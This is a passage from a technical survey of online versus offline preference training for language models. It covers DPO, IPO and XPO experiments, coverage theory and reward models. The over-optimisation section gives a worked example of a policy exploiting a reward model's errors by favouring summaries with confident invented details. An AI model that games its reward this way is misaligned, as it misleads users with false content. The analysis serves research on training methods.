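Some of the gap may also be specific to the IPO loss. Calandriello and colleagues showed that changing the source of the responses changes IPO's optimal policy, even with perfect data. Tang and colleagues, however, expected similar results for DPO because earlier experiments had found similar trade-offs between KL divergence and performance for the two losses.

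### An online run, stored and shuffled

An obvious explanation for the gap is that online training covers a wider range of responses, because it samples from many successive versions of the policy. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy offline on them. The run used 32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps, or about 128,000 pairs in total.

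Tang and colleagues confirmed that if the new policy is trained on the pairs in their original order, it repeats the online run almost exactly, because it starts from the same model and receives the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs. The prompts, responses and labels stayed the same, but the policy no longer trained on each pair at the stage when it had been generated. On most tasks, training on the shuffled pairs was little better than training on the original offline dataset, so most of the advantage of online training disappeared.

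Performance stayed about the same when the order was shuffled slightly, and dropped only with more extensive shuffling. Pairs from a slightly older policy are apparently good enough.

One possible reason order matters is that a policy can learn to rank responses it almost never writes. Suppose the late pairs compare two styles of answer, each of which the starting model uses once in a million attempts, and the judge always prefers the first. With beta at 0.1, the target of the IPO loss defined earlier is for the first style to be about 148 times as likely as the second. The policy can reach this target exactly while using the preferred style only about once in 7,000 attempts. In an online run, the two styles would appear in the data only after the policy had started to use them, so learning to prefer one would noticeably change what it writes.

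Tang and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. When they used the trained policies to predict which response in a stored pair was better, offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and online policies slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, those that classified more accurately did not tend to write better responses.

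The winning responses in the stored dataset became less likely under every kind of training, most of all under offline training. Tajwar and colleagues found that this effect depends on the model and data. In their experiments, DPO made the winning responses less likely for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model but more likely for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. They suggest that the larger model had enough capacity to separate the responses, which also differed more in meaning.

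### Exceptions to the shuffling result

On the Chatbot Arena task, the shuffled pairs nearly matched online training. Coverage may therefore explain most of the gap on some tasks, although the gap on this task was smaller to begin with.

Shuffling also did little harm when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to reproduce the better of two responses. Online training still beat training on the original dataset on most tasks, but training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. This loss raises the probability of good responses directly, however unlikely they are, whereas a policy can meet IPO's target by changing only the ratio between the probabilities of two unlikely responses. That difference may explain why order mattered less, but the experiment does not test this.

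The third exception is policy size. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiments with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks they tested, larger policies learned much more from the shuffled pairs and came closer to the online result. The gap between online training and training on the original dataset also narrowed, but more slowly. Order may therefore matter less for today's much larger models, while coverage still matters. The trend is hard to extrapolate from three model sizes, especially because the larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

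None of these exceptions gives a developer a low-compute substitute for online training. Someone must first complete an online run to obtain the shuffled pairs.

### Closeness to the starting model

Tang and colleagues tested whether the quality of the data caused the poor results. An online run begins with mediocre responses, and shuffling spreads them throughout training. They had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the 11-billion-parameter model label them. These responses were much better than the original ones, but a policy trained on them offline improved only slightly on the starting model.

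Another experiment varied the sources of the two responses in each pair. One dataset paired responses from the starting model with responses from the online policy after 800 steps. A second paired the online policy's responses after 800 steps with its responses after 4,000. The first dataset, which included the starting model's own responses, gave better results, even though the responses in the second were better overall and both datasets offered a clear contrast between an earlier and a later policy.

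The original dataset was also hard to improve on. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on both responses from every stored pair, so the model already wrote similar text. In these experiments, using responses close to what the starting model would write helped more than using high-quality responses or pairs with a large contrast between them.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* found, in apparent contrast, that better chosen responses produce better policies, but it changed quality in a different way. It selected better responses from a fixed pool for each prompt, while Tang and colleagues sampled from a policy that had moved far from the starting model. Better responses may help as long as they are not too unlikely under the policy. Much larger models may also learn more from responses unlike their own.

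Tang and colleagues say that existing theory does not predict the failure of the high-quality data. In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that generated the data, but the derivation assumes that this policy gives every response a nonzero probability. The final online policy rarely produced responses like the starting model's, so its pairs contained almost no evidence about the mistakes that the new policy would make at the start of training.

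### When fresh samples matter

Tajwar and colleagues (2024) argue that whether new samples are worth generating depends on whether the best responses are already likely under the reference model.

One experiment used an artificial problem in which every response is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the true reward is known. One reward function was highest for tokens that the reference model rarely produced, and the other near its most common tokens. The policy sampled several responses and trained on the best. Taking small batches of samples frequently worked better than taking large batches occasionally, for the same total number of samples. The difference was large when the best tokens were rare and much smaller when they were common.

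They then tested language models on tasks where the true reward depended only on length. They trained a separate reward model on preference pairs and used its scores to train the policy. Each update used 64 responses, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time. With 256, the last update of each round used responses from a policy three updates old.

| Task | Preferred responses | Effect of fresher samples |
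|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest, which the reference model rarely writes | Faster progress and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | Those closest to the average length of 203 | Almost none |
| Skew Length | The shortest, with mostly shortened preference data | Faster progress, with larger differences than in Min Length |

For Skew Length, Tajwar and colleagues shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data to random lengths, most of them small. The other 5% were ordinary samples from the SFT model. The dataset therefore contained many responses of the best kind, but the policy seldom wrote such responses at the start of training. Frequently sampling new responses helped even with these responses in the data, and it made more difference to the reward model's scores than in Min Length.

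All these policies were online to some degree, so the tests compared fresher samples with slightly older ones. Tajwar and colleagues also compared ordinary offline DPO with a version that samples its pairs from the current policy. The on-policy version learned faster and reached a better result on Min Length and Skew Length. On Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally.

Length is a simple goal, and a policy can shorten its answers without learning anything new about their content. But a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model also earned higher rewards with fresher samples on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Tajwar and colleagues note that human preference labels tend to favour responses much longer than the reference model usually writes. Real preference data may therefore often resemble the tasks where fresh samples matter.

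Developers can also reuse each sample for several updates. On Min Length, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because it filters out outdated samples. A method that imitates the best of several samples did better with two updates than with one, but worse with many. DPO has no built-in filter for old samples, so a developer who reuses pairs has to limit the reuse in some other way.

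### Why coverage may be necessary but not sufficient

Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs usually worked much less well than the pairs from the online run, even though they were just as broad. Song and colleagues' coverage theory, described earlier, seems to imply instead that a sufficiently broad fixed dataset should be enough.

Part of the answer is that coverage depends on the policy. The shuffled pairs cover the policies that the online run passed through, because those policies generated them. A policy trained on the same pairs in a different order takes a different path and may start to generate responses that the stored pairs don't cover.

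Coverage guarantees also concern the policy that minimises the loss, or one whose learned rewards are accurate. They do not show that a few thousand gradient steps will find such a policy, or that every order of the data will lead to it. Training may therefore fail to make good use of the stored pairs even when they contain enough information. Larger models may make better use of the same pairs, which would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling has less effect on larger policies.

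Coverage can still be necessary, since reordering the pairs cannot supply a preference that is missing from all of them. The strongest coverage argument for online training is that it can improve coverage during training.

### The coverage improvement principle

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) develops this argument mathematically. A slightly improved policy generates more of the responses that matter, so the next batch of labels is more informative. Training on that batch improves the policy further, and the improvement speeds up.

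The proof uses the kind of policy in Song and colleagues' three-response example, which reweights the reference model by a weighted sum of each response's features $\phi(x,y)$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. The best policy has weights $\theta^*$, which are at most a distance $R$ from the starting weights. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs, and the learner fits new weights to that batch alone with the DPO loss. The loss uses the original reference model in every round.

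The paper measures coverage by features, much as Song and colleagues do: the sampling policy's responses must vary in every direction in which the best policy's responses vary. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the best policy by any policy within distance $r$ of it. This number is 1 when the two policies are the same, and it is never more than $e^{2r}$. Leaving out several constants and logarithms, which I have collected in $c$, the distance after each round satisfies

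$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}.$$

A shorter distance gives better coverage, which in turn shortens the next distance. Suppose the starting distance is 5, coverage is as bad as the limit allows, and $c/n$ is 0.0001. The table compares a learner that samples each batch from its latest policy with one that takes every batch from the starting model and trains on all of them together.

| Source of pairs | Distance after 1 batch | After 2 batches | After 3 batches |
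|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 1.48 | 0.044 | 0.0105 |
| Starting model | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.86 |

The learner confined to the starting model would need about 20,000 batches to reach the distance that the on-policy learner reaches in three. However, the batches must be large enough for the first round to make progress. If they were 25 times smaller, the formula would give a distance of 7.4 after the first round, which is larger than the starting distance and so would not guarantee any progress.

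The general result has the same form. To come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best weights, a learner confined to pairs from the starting model needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs in the worst case, whatever method it uses. On-policy DPO needs on the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

again without some logarithmic factors. If $C(R)$ is a million, $R$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, these formulas give 100 million pairs for the offline learner and about 4.6 million for the on-policy one. Both need roughly a million before they can learn much at all, because both have to begin with what the starting model happens to write.

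The worst case occurs when the starting model rarely gives the responses that matter. When it already gives them often, $C(R)$ is small and the two learners need similar amounts of data. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh samples hardly help when the best responses are already likely.

### How far the theory applies

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the features can express the best policy. It also assumes that this policy's responses vary in every feature direction and that coverage does not worsen too erratically with distance. The simplest form of the result further assumes bounded rewards. A large language model's internal features change during training, so the formula cannot predict how many pairs it will need.

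The most important assumption is that the judge's labels come from the true preferences, so each new batch adds information about what people want. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the online judge was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so its labels added no new information. Coverage improvement with true labels therefore cannot fully explain their result. The quality of the judge must also matter, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) suggests that a weak judge may have to be updated as the policy changes.

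Under slightly stronger assumptions, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows that the first and last batches should be the largest. Early batches must be large because coverage is still poor, and the final one must be large to reduce random error.

The paper's well-chosen offline source is a fixed distribution that supplies half of each batch, while the current policy supplies the other half. The distribution is designed so that no response is too hard to predict from the others. In the simplified model, the method needs only two rounds, and the amount of data it needs no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the best responses. But designing the distribution requires searching over the possible responses to each prompt, which nobody can do exactly for long texts. The paper's main experiments use ordinary on-policy sampling instead.

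### Experiments on coverage improvement

The first experiment compares stored and fresh pairs on summarisation. A Pythia model of about 1 billion parameters wrote two summaries for each Reddit post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. The on-policy version of the policy wrote new summaries before each of five rounds, while the offline version trained five times on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, but the offline version stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass through the data.

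Both versions started with the same generator, prompts and judge, so the offline policy was not disadvantaged by training on another model's writing style. However, the on-policy version also trained on five times as many different pairs. A fairer test of whether refreshing the pairs helps would give the offline policy five sets of responses from the starting model.

The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-adjusted win rates.

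| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 75.9 | 52.5 |
| Stored pairs, three passes | 41.3 | 76.5 | 57.2 |
| Fresh pairs, one round | 39.8 | 76.8 | 53.6 |
| Fresh pairs, two rounds | 43.2 | 77.4 | 54.9 |
| Fresh pairs, three rounds | 45.4 | 77.3 | 55.5 |

Training for three rounds on fresh pairs scored 4.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than making three passes over stored pairs. The gain shrank with each round, from 7.9 points to 3.3 and then 2.3. The theory predicts that the distance to the best policy shrinks quickly, but win rate doesn't measure that distance, so these figures neither confirm nor contradict the predicted speed.

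Fresh pairs had much less effect on the other tests. The model trained on them scored 0.8 points higher on school maths and 1.7 points lower on TruthfulQA than the model trained on stored pairs, and the two scored the same on MMLU. Fresh pairs helped mainly on the kind of open-ended answers that the reward model scored during training.

### How often to refresh the pairs

Fully online training may not be necessary. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how many updates they made before copying the latest policy into the system that generates responses. They call training "semi-online" if this copying happens regularly but not after every update.

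One study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and, separately, on ordinary user requests from WildChat. For maths, a program checked each answer, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. For the user requests, a reward model chose the best and worst responses to form each pair. In the offline condition, the model wrote all the responses before training began.

| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
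|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

The first two tests measure maths accuracy, and the other two use GPT-4o to judge answers to general instructions against each other. On maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update, and both clearly beat offline training. GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with the average of a group, gave similar results, with 58.1% on Math500.

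The instruction-following results are less clear. Refreshing the pairs every ten updates matched online training on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 7.4 points lower on Arena-Hard. With an older version of GPT-4 as judge, that gap was only 1.7 points. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform similarly, but their evidence supports this better for maths than for general instructions.

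Training on user requests became unstable with 100 updates between refreshes. Those experiments used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered all of them, so the policy would have trained on responses to each prompt about three times between refreshes. The maths dataset, by contrast, had over 260,000 problems. The instability may have come from the repeated prompts or the different training settings, as well as from the age of the responses.

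A single refresh schedule is unlikely to suit every task, because the need for new pairs depends on how far the policy has moved since the last refresh. A policy trained with a low learning rate may change less in 100 updates than another does in ten. This would also explain why a small amount of shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiments. A developer could measure the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that wrote the latest pairs, and refresh the pairs when it becomes too large.

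Less frequent refreshes can also save time. If the generator stays the same for 100 updates, many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues. The saving is likely to be greatest for large models and for agents whose attempts take a long time. The judge still has to label every new pair, so human labelling remains expensive.

### Whether to refresh the reference model as well

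Some iterative methods also replace the reference model after each round. This changes the goal of training. If every round perfectly solves the KL-penalised problem from the previous policy, then after $K$ rounds the result is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. Three rounds with beta at 0.1 are equivalent to one round with beta at about 0.033. With more rounds, the policy eventually gives only the response with the highest reward, and any error in the reward model has more influence.

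*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* therefore recommends keeping the original reference model or correcting for any change to it. Its experiments support this weakly. REBEL, a method that trains on differences in reward and updates its reference model, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A corrected version kept improving and reached 44.1%.

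However, Lanchantin and colleagues found that when the reference model stayed fixed in their maths experiments, responses sometimes became extremely short and performance dropped. Updating the reference model along with the generator reduced this risk. The theory describes the policy that perfect training would reach, so it doesn't address this instability in real training. To keep training stable, a developer may have to accept a target policy that changes as the reference model is updated.

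### Fresh answers to a narrow set of prompts

Refreshing the responses does not add new kinds of prompts. When Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO on WildChat requests alone, the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 27.8 to 50.4, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Despite the fresh responses, the training included too few prompts, or no rewards, that would preserve the model's ability to solve maths problems.

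Training on maths prompts and user requests together from the start avoided the loss. The model reached 57.3% on Math500, close to the 58.7% from maths training alone. It scored 57.1 on Arena-Hard, better than with training on user requests alone. The mixed run used many more prompts, so its improvement on general instructions may come partly from the larger dataset.

The order of training mattered too. A model trained first on maths and then on WildChat scored 33.3% on Math500, while the reverse order gave 54.7%. Online training keeps the responses up to date with the policy, but the policy can still lose a skill when the current prompts no longer require it.

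## Scoring new responses with a reward model trained on old pairs

Many online methods collect no new human labels. The policy writes new responses, and a reward model trained on the stored pairs scores them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why this approach often beats DPO on the same pairs, when in theory it should make no difference.

### Why the extra step should not help

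A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training pairs do. Sampling new responses from the policy doesn't add any, because people haven't judged them.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods have the same solutions. The reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the model's scores in place of the implicit rewards. The best policy for the learned reward has an implicit reward equal to it, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. If the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards, neither method can fit the pairs better than the other.

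This holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, but it assumes perfect optimisation. The two methods may still differ in practice, because a narrow dataset usually has many solutions and they may not find the same one.

### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a generation-verification gap, meaning that a rule for judging responses is often simpler than a rule for writing them. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the best direction at every point.

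Language models write one token at a time, so they face a similar difficulty. With beta at 1 and no reference model, the ideal policy chooses each token with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q)$, where

$$Q(x,s)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s}\exp\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

and $s$ is the text so far, including the candidate token. Each token's score depends on every way the response could continue, whereas a reward model scores only finished responses. DPO has to learn these token scores directly from the pairs.

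The explanation also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when they could represent complicated ones. Training a reward model then tends to find a simple rule that fits the pairs. Reinforcement learning turns this rule into a policy, so the search is limited to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well but don't correspond to any simple rule.

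### Testing the explanation

To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, with one extra layer to produce a score, and was trained on the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt and the reward model picked the best and worst. Offline and online training used the same loss and settings, and GPT-4o judged the final summaries.

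Online training did better. It also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO on the pairs used to train the reward model. Swamy and colleagues then tested several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Gave offline DPO a second pass through the data | Online training still did better |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripled the data for online training by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
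| Reward models make better use of varied data | Used only pairs written by the SFT model | A round of online training still improved the DPO policy |

The last test is less clear than the others. With these narrower pairs, online training from the SFT model roughly matched offline DPO. The improvement came from another round, which started from the DPO policy and used it as the reference model. This let the policy move further from the original SFT model, which may explain some of the gain.

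An ordinary reward model classified held-out pairs more accurately than one that added up token probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate. They ranked in the same order at picking the best of many new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. It could also mean that the number of pairs limited all the reward models.

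### When the advantage should disappear

If the explanation is right, online training should not help when judging a response is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. A round of online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

The other case scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human-written one, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training did not improve the score, but a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

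Both results fit the prediction, but each task changed more than how hard judging is relative to writing. For instance, two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method.

Online training's advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, because the pairs would then determine the policy completely. But Swamy and colleagues found that online training stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead across different fractions of the summarisation dataset. The available pairs may have been far too few for the gap to close.

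### Reward-model accuracy as the policy changes

Tang and colleagues trained a preference model on stored pairs and tracked how often it agreed with the 11-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judgement when comparing responses from an online run. The preference model was generally much more accurate than the offline or online policy used as a classifier, which supports the idea that judging is easier to learn. However, unlike the policies, it had the advantage of reading both responses together. Swamy and colleagues' reward models scored each response separately and still beat DPO's implicit reward.

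The reward model's accuracy fell as the online run continued. Its training pairs came from the original dataset, and the policy's responses became less and less like them. Sampling from the current policy doesn't update the reward model, so it increasingly scores text for which the stored pairs provide little evidence.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the scores a reward model gives but makes the responses worse. A reward model's errors may be harmless at first because they affect only rare responses. But training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those whose scores are too high.

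For example, suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's summaries contains a confident, invented detail. The reward model gives these summaries a score 1 higher than ordinary ones, but their true reward is 1 lower. With beta at 0.1, the best policy for the learned reward changes as follows:

| Type of summary | Learned reward | True reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
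| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 99.99% | 31% |
| Invented detail | 1 | −1 | 0.01% | 69% |

The average learned reward rises from almost zero to 0.69, while the average true reward falls to −0.69. If the reference model wrote 1,000 stored pairs, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains an invented detail. In that case, no stored pair contradicts the incorrect score, so a perfect result on the old data would not reveal the mistake.

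A KL penalty or a limit on the reward, as in the theory above, restricts how far the policy can exploit the error but doesn't correct it. DPO can fail in the same way, because its implicit reward comes from the same pairs.

### Collecting labels on the new responses

The most direct fix is to have people compare the current policy's responses and then retrain the reward model. In the example, a hundred new pairs would include about 43 that compare an ordinary summary with one that contains an invented detail. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ordinary summary would win about 31 of these comparisons.

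*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that reward models become unreliable at high scores because their training responses come from the initial model and are mostly of lower quality. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic addressed this with "iterated online RLHF", collecting comparisons of responses from several stages of training and using them to update the reward model and policy. The paper cautions that its comparison with an earlier run on fixed data was imperfect because the online run had about 20% more data and better settings.

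Meta used a similar process for *Llama 2* (2023). It collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and as newer chat models became available, it used them to write the responses. The share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply. This is a natural result of better models, but many later labels therefore give less information about which response is better.

### How much repeated collection helps

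Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of collecting labels and retraining. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human labellers and labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. These labels were used to train a much smaller reward model, which was then used to train a 410-million-parameter policy. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy had plenty of opportunity to exploit the smaller reward model's errors.

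In the first round, the true score became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. Retraining on all the labels collected so far worked best, but training on only the latest batch also prevented the collapse. That batch was no larger than the first, so the amount of data alone can't explain the improvement. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

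Retraining the reward model did not always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each round from the SFT model was more reliable, but it discards whatever the previous policy had learned.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with up to 200,000 simulated labels. The offline method collected every label on the starting model's responses. A second method updated the policy every 25,600 comparisons and collected new labels on the updated policy's responses. A third updated both the policy and the reward model every 64 comparisons. Both did much better than the offline method with the same number of labels.

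The best version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. It also selected pairs for which the reward model's prediction was uncertain, so fresh responses alone do not explain the tenfold reduction. Asghari and colleagues had less success when they tried to update the policy without a reward model. A reward model let them train on many more responses than they labelled, which is useful even when judging responses is no easier than writing them.

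New labels alone did not make training stable. Earlier online methods eventually collapsed in these experiments, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

Developers can also reserve new labels for difficult prompts. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) trains several reward models and has each pick the best of 20 responses from the current policy. If the models disagree strongly, an outside judge labels a pair. Otherwise, the reward models supply the label. The policy trains on the reward models' labels, but the reward models don't, because that would reinforce their errors. With about 30,000 outside labels, this method gave higher win rates than online DPO for two small models.

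Reward models trained on the same narrow pairs can agree and still be wrong. If they all overrate invented details, the method will not collect the label that would correct them. Singhal and colleagues keep each reward model close to its own random starting weights to make disagreement more likely, but this does not guarantee that the models will disagree about every unfamiliar response.

### Reusing the old labels

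If new labels are too expensive, a developer can try to adapt the reward model using the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it with more weight on stored pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. When the reference model wrote the pairs, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

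On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. But the method also makes the latest policy the new reference model and resets part of the training system. A separate set of single runs shows how much these changes contribute:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with optimiser and critic reset | 60.0% |
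| PPO with updated reference model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Updating the reference model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The reweighting was also much weaker than the formula suggests, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the ratios to the power of 0.001 to avoid relying on a few pairs. A pair that had become a billion times as likely would get only about 2% more weight. Retraining may have helped, but these results are weak evidence that the reweighting itself did.

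*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better results on a separate test. If a kind of response never appears in the old labelled pairs, no adjustment to their labels can reliably show that people dislike it. Reweighting the 1,000 pairs in the earlier example would not help if none contained an invented detail.

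### What AI judges add

An AI judge can add information that the stored pairs lack, because it has learned from other text and often from other people's labels. It might reject a false claim about chemistry even if none of the pairs concerns chemistry. The argument that a reward model adds no information applies only when the model has learned only from the stored pairs.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) scores new responses with a preference model trained on a varied collection of public datasets, because open-source developers can rarely afford human labels throughout training. The variety broadens the evidence behind the labels, but the model may still become less accurate as the policy's responses become less like those in the datasets.

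A reward model's accuracy does not always deteriorate quickly as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate whether a small Qwen model's answers were correct, and checked 25,600 of them against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the Qwen model's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge. This is encouraging for tasks with clear answers, but it doesn't show that a judge would stay reliable over longer training or on open-ended requests.

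A judge may also share errors with the policy, especially if both were trained on similar text or one was trained on the other's responses. If both reproduce the same false claim, the judge will tend to score responses that repeat it higher. Collecting more labels would then reinforce the mistake, because a shared error pushes every label on that subject in the same direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs. Shared preferences could have a similar effect. The 21 models in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey expressed a much narrower range of values than people did, so a judge with the same tendencies might not penalise a policy for them.

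Evaluation can miss these errors if the same judge both labels the data and measures the result. Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano for both in one experiment, and their method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. This shows that the policy learned to write summaries that GPT-4.1 nano picks more often, but not that people would prefer them. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues have the same limitation, because simulated labellers also provided the final scores. A developer can look for shared errors by asking people to check some of the current policy's responses, especially those the judge rates most highly.

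## Why sampling from the current policy can still miss good responses

A policy can learn from fresh samples only about the responses that appear in them, because a judge can't prefer a response that hasn't been sampled. If the policy gives a response with probability $p$, the response takes $1/p$ samples on average to appear once. A response with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, but only a 6% chance of appearing in 64.

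*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "passive exploration" for methods such as online DPO, which label whatever responses the current policy happens to produce. In deliberate exploration, the training method steers the policy towards responses whose value is still uncertain.

Passive exploration can work well when improvement is gradual, because each round of training makes the policy more likely to sample slightly better answers. Some tasks don't allow gradual improvement. For example, a judge may rate a proof that is one step from working no higher than a hopeless one.

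### A problem that online DPO can fail to solve

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail on a problem with one prompt and two responses. The responses have rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the reference model gives the better one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. The learner can choose only between the reference model and the best policy for these rewards.

After each round of online DPO, the learner picks whichever of the two policies has the lower loss on all the pairs so far. If every pair contains the worse response twice, both policies have the same loss, so the learner may keep the reference model. Gradient descent would also keep the reference model, because the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel when the responses are identical.

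This can continue for up to

$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, during which the policy's score on the training objective stays at least 1/8 below the best possible. In the published version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) show that the chance of such a run is at least one in four.

| Beta | Better response's probability under the reference model | Rounds without progress |
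|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 21% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | About 134,000 |

In every row, the best policy gives the better response more than 99% of the time. The result holds only when beta is below about 0.087, which excludes the common setting of 0.1. It matters little at 0.05 and becomes serious only when the developer allows large departures from the reference model.

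In the proof, the search takes longer as beta falls only because the better response is also made rarer. A rarer response can still matter at a small beta because the best policy multiplies its probability by more. If we fix the reference probability at 0.19%, the response takes equally long to appear at any beta, but missing it matters more when beta is small. The reference model scores about 0.37 below the best policy on the objective when beta is 0.02, and only 0.02 below when beta is 0.1.

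Changing the reference model would not remove the problem. Xie and colleagues show that for any reference model, there is a task with $K$ responses in which the least likely response has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0, and online DPO can go $K/2$ rounds without making progress. With 1,000 responses, that is 500 rounds, and the result applies when beta is at most about 0.018.

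Every pair in these examples is on-policy, so stale data does not cause the failure. However, both proofs treat the responses as unrelated, whereas a language model may learn about a rare response from similar responses or from other prompts. The results therefore show that on-policy sampling can fail, but not how often it does.

### How XPO rewards optimism

Xie and colleagues' alternative, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), makes two changes to online DPO. Each round has three steps:

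1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y$.
2. A judge labels the pair, which joins all the earlier pairs.
3. The learner chooses the next policy by minimising the DPO loss plus a new term:

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big)$$

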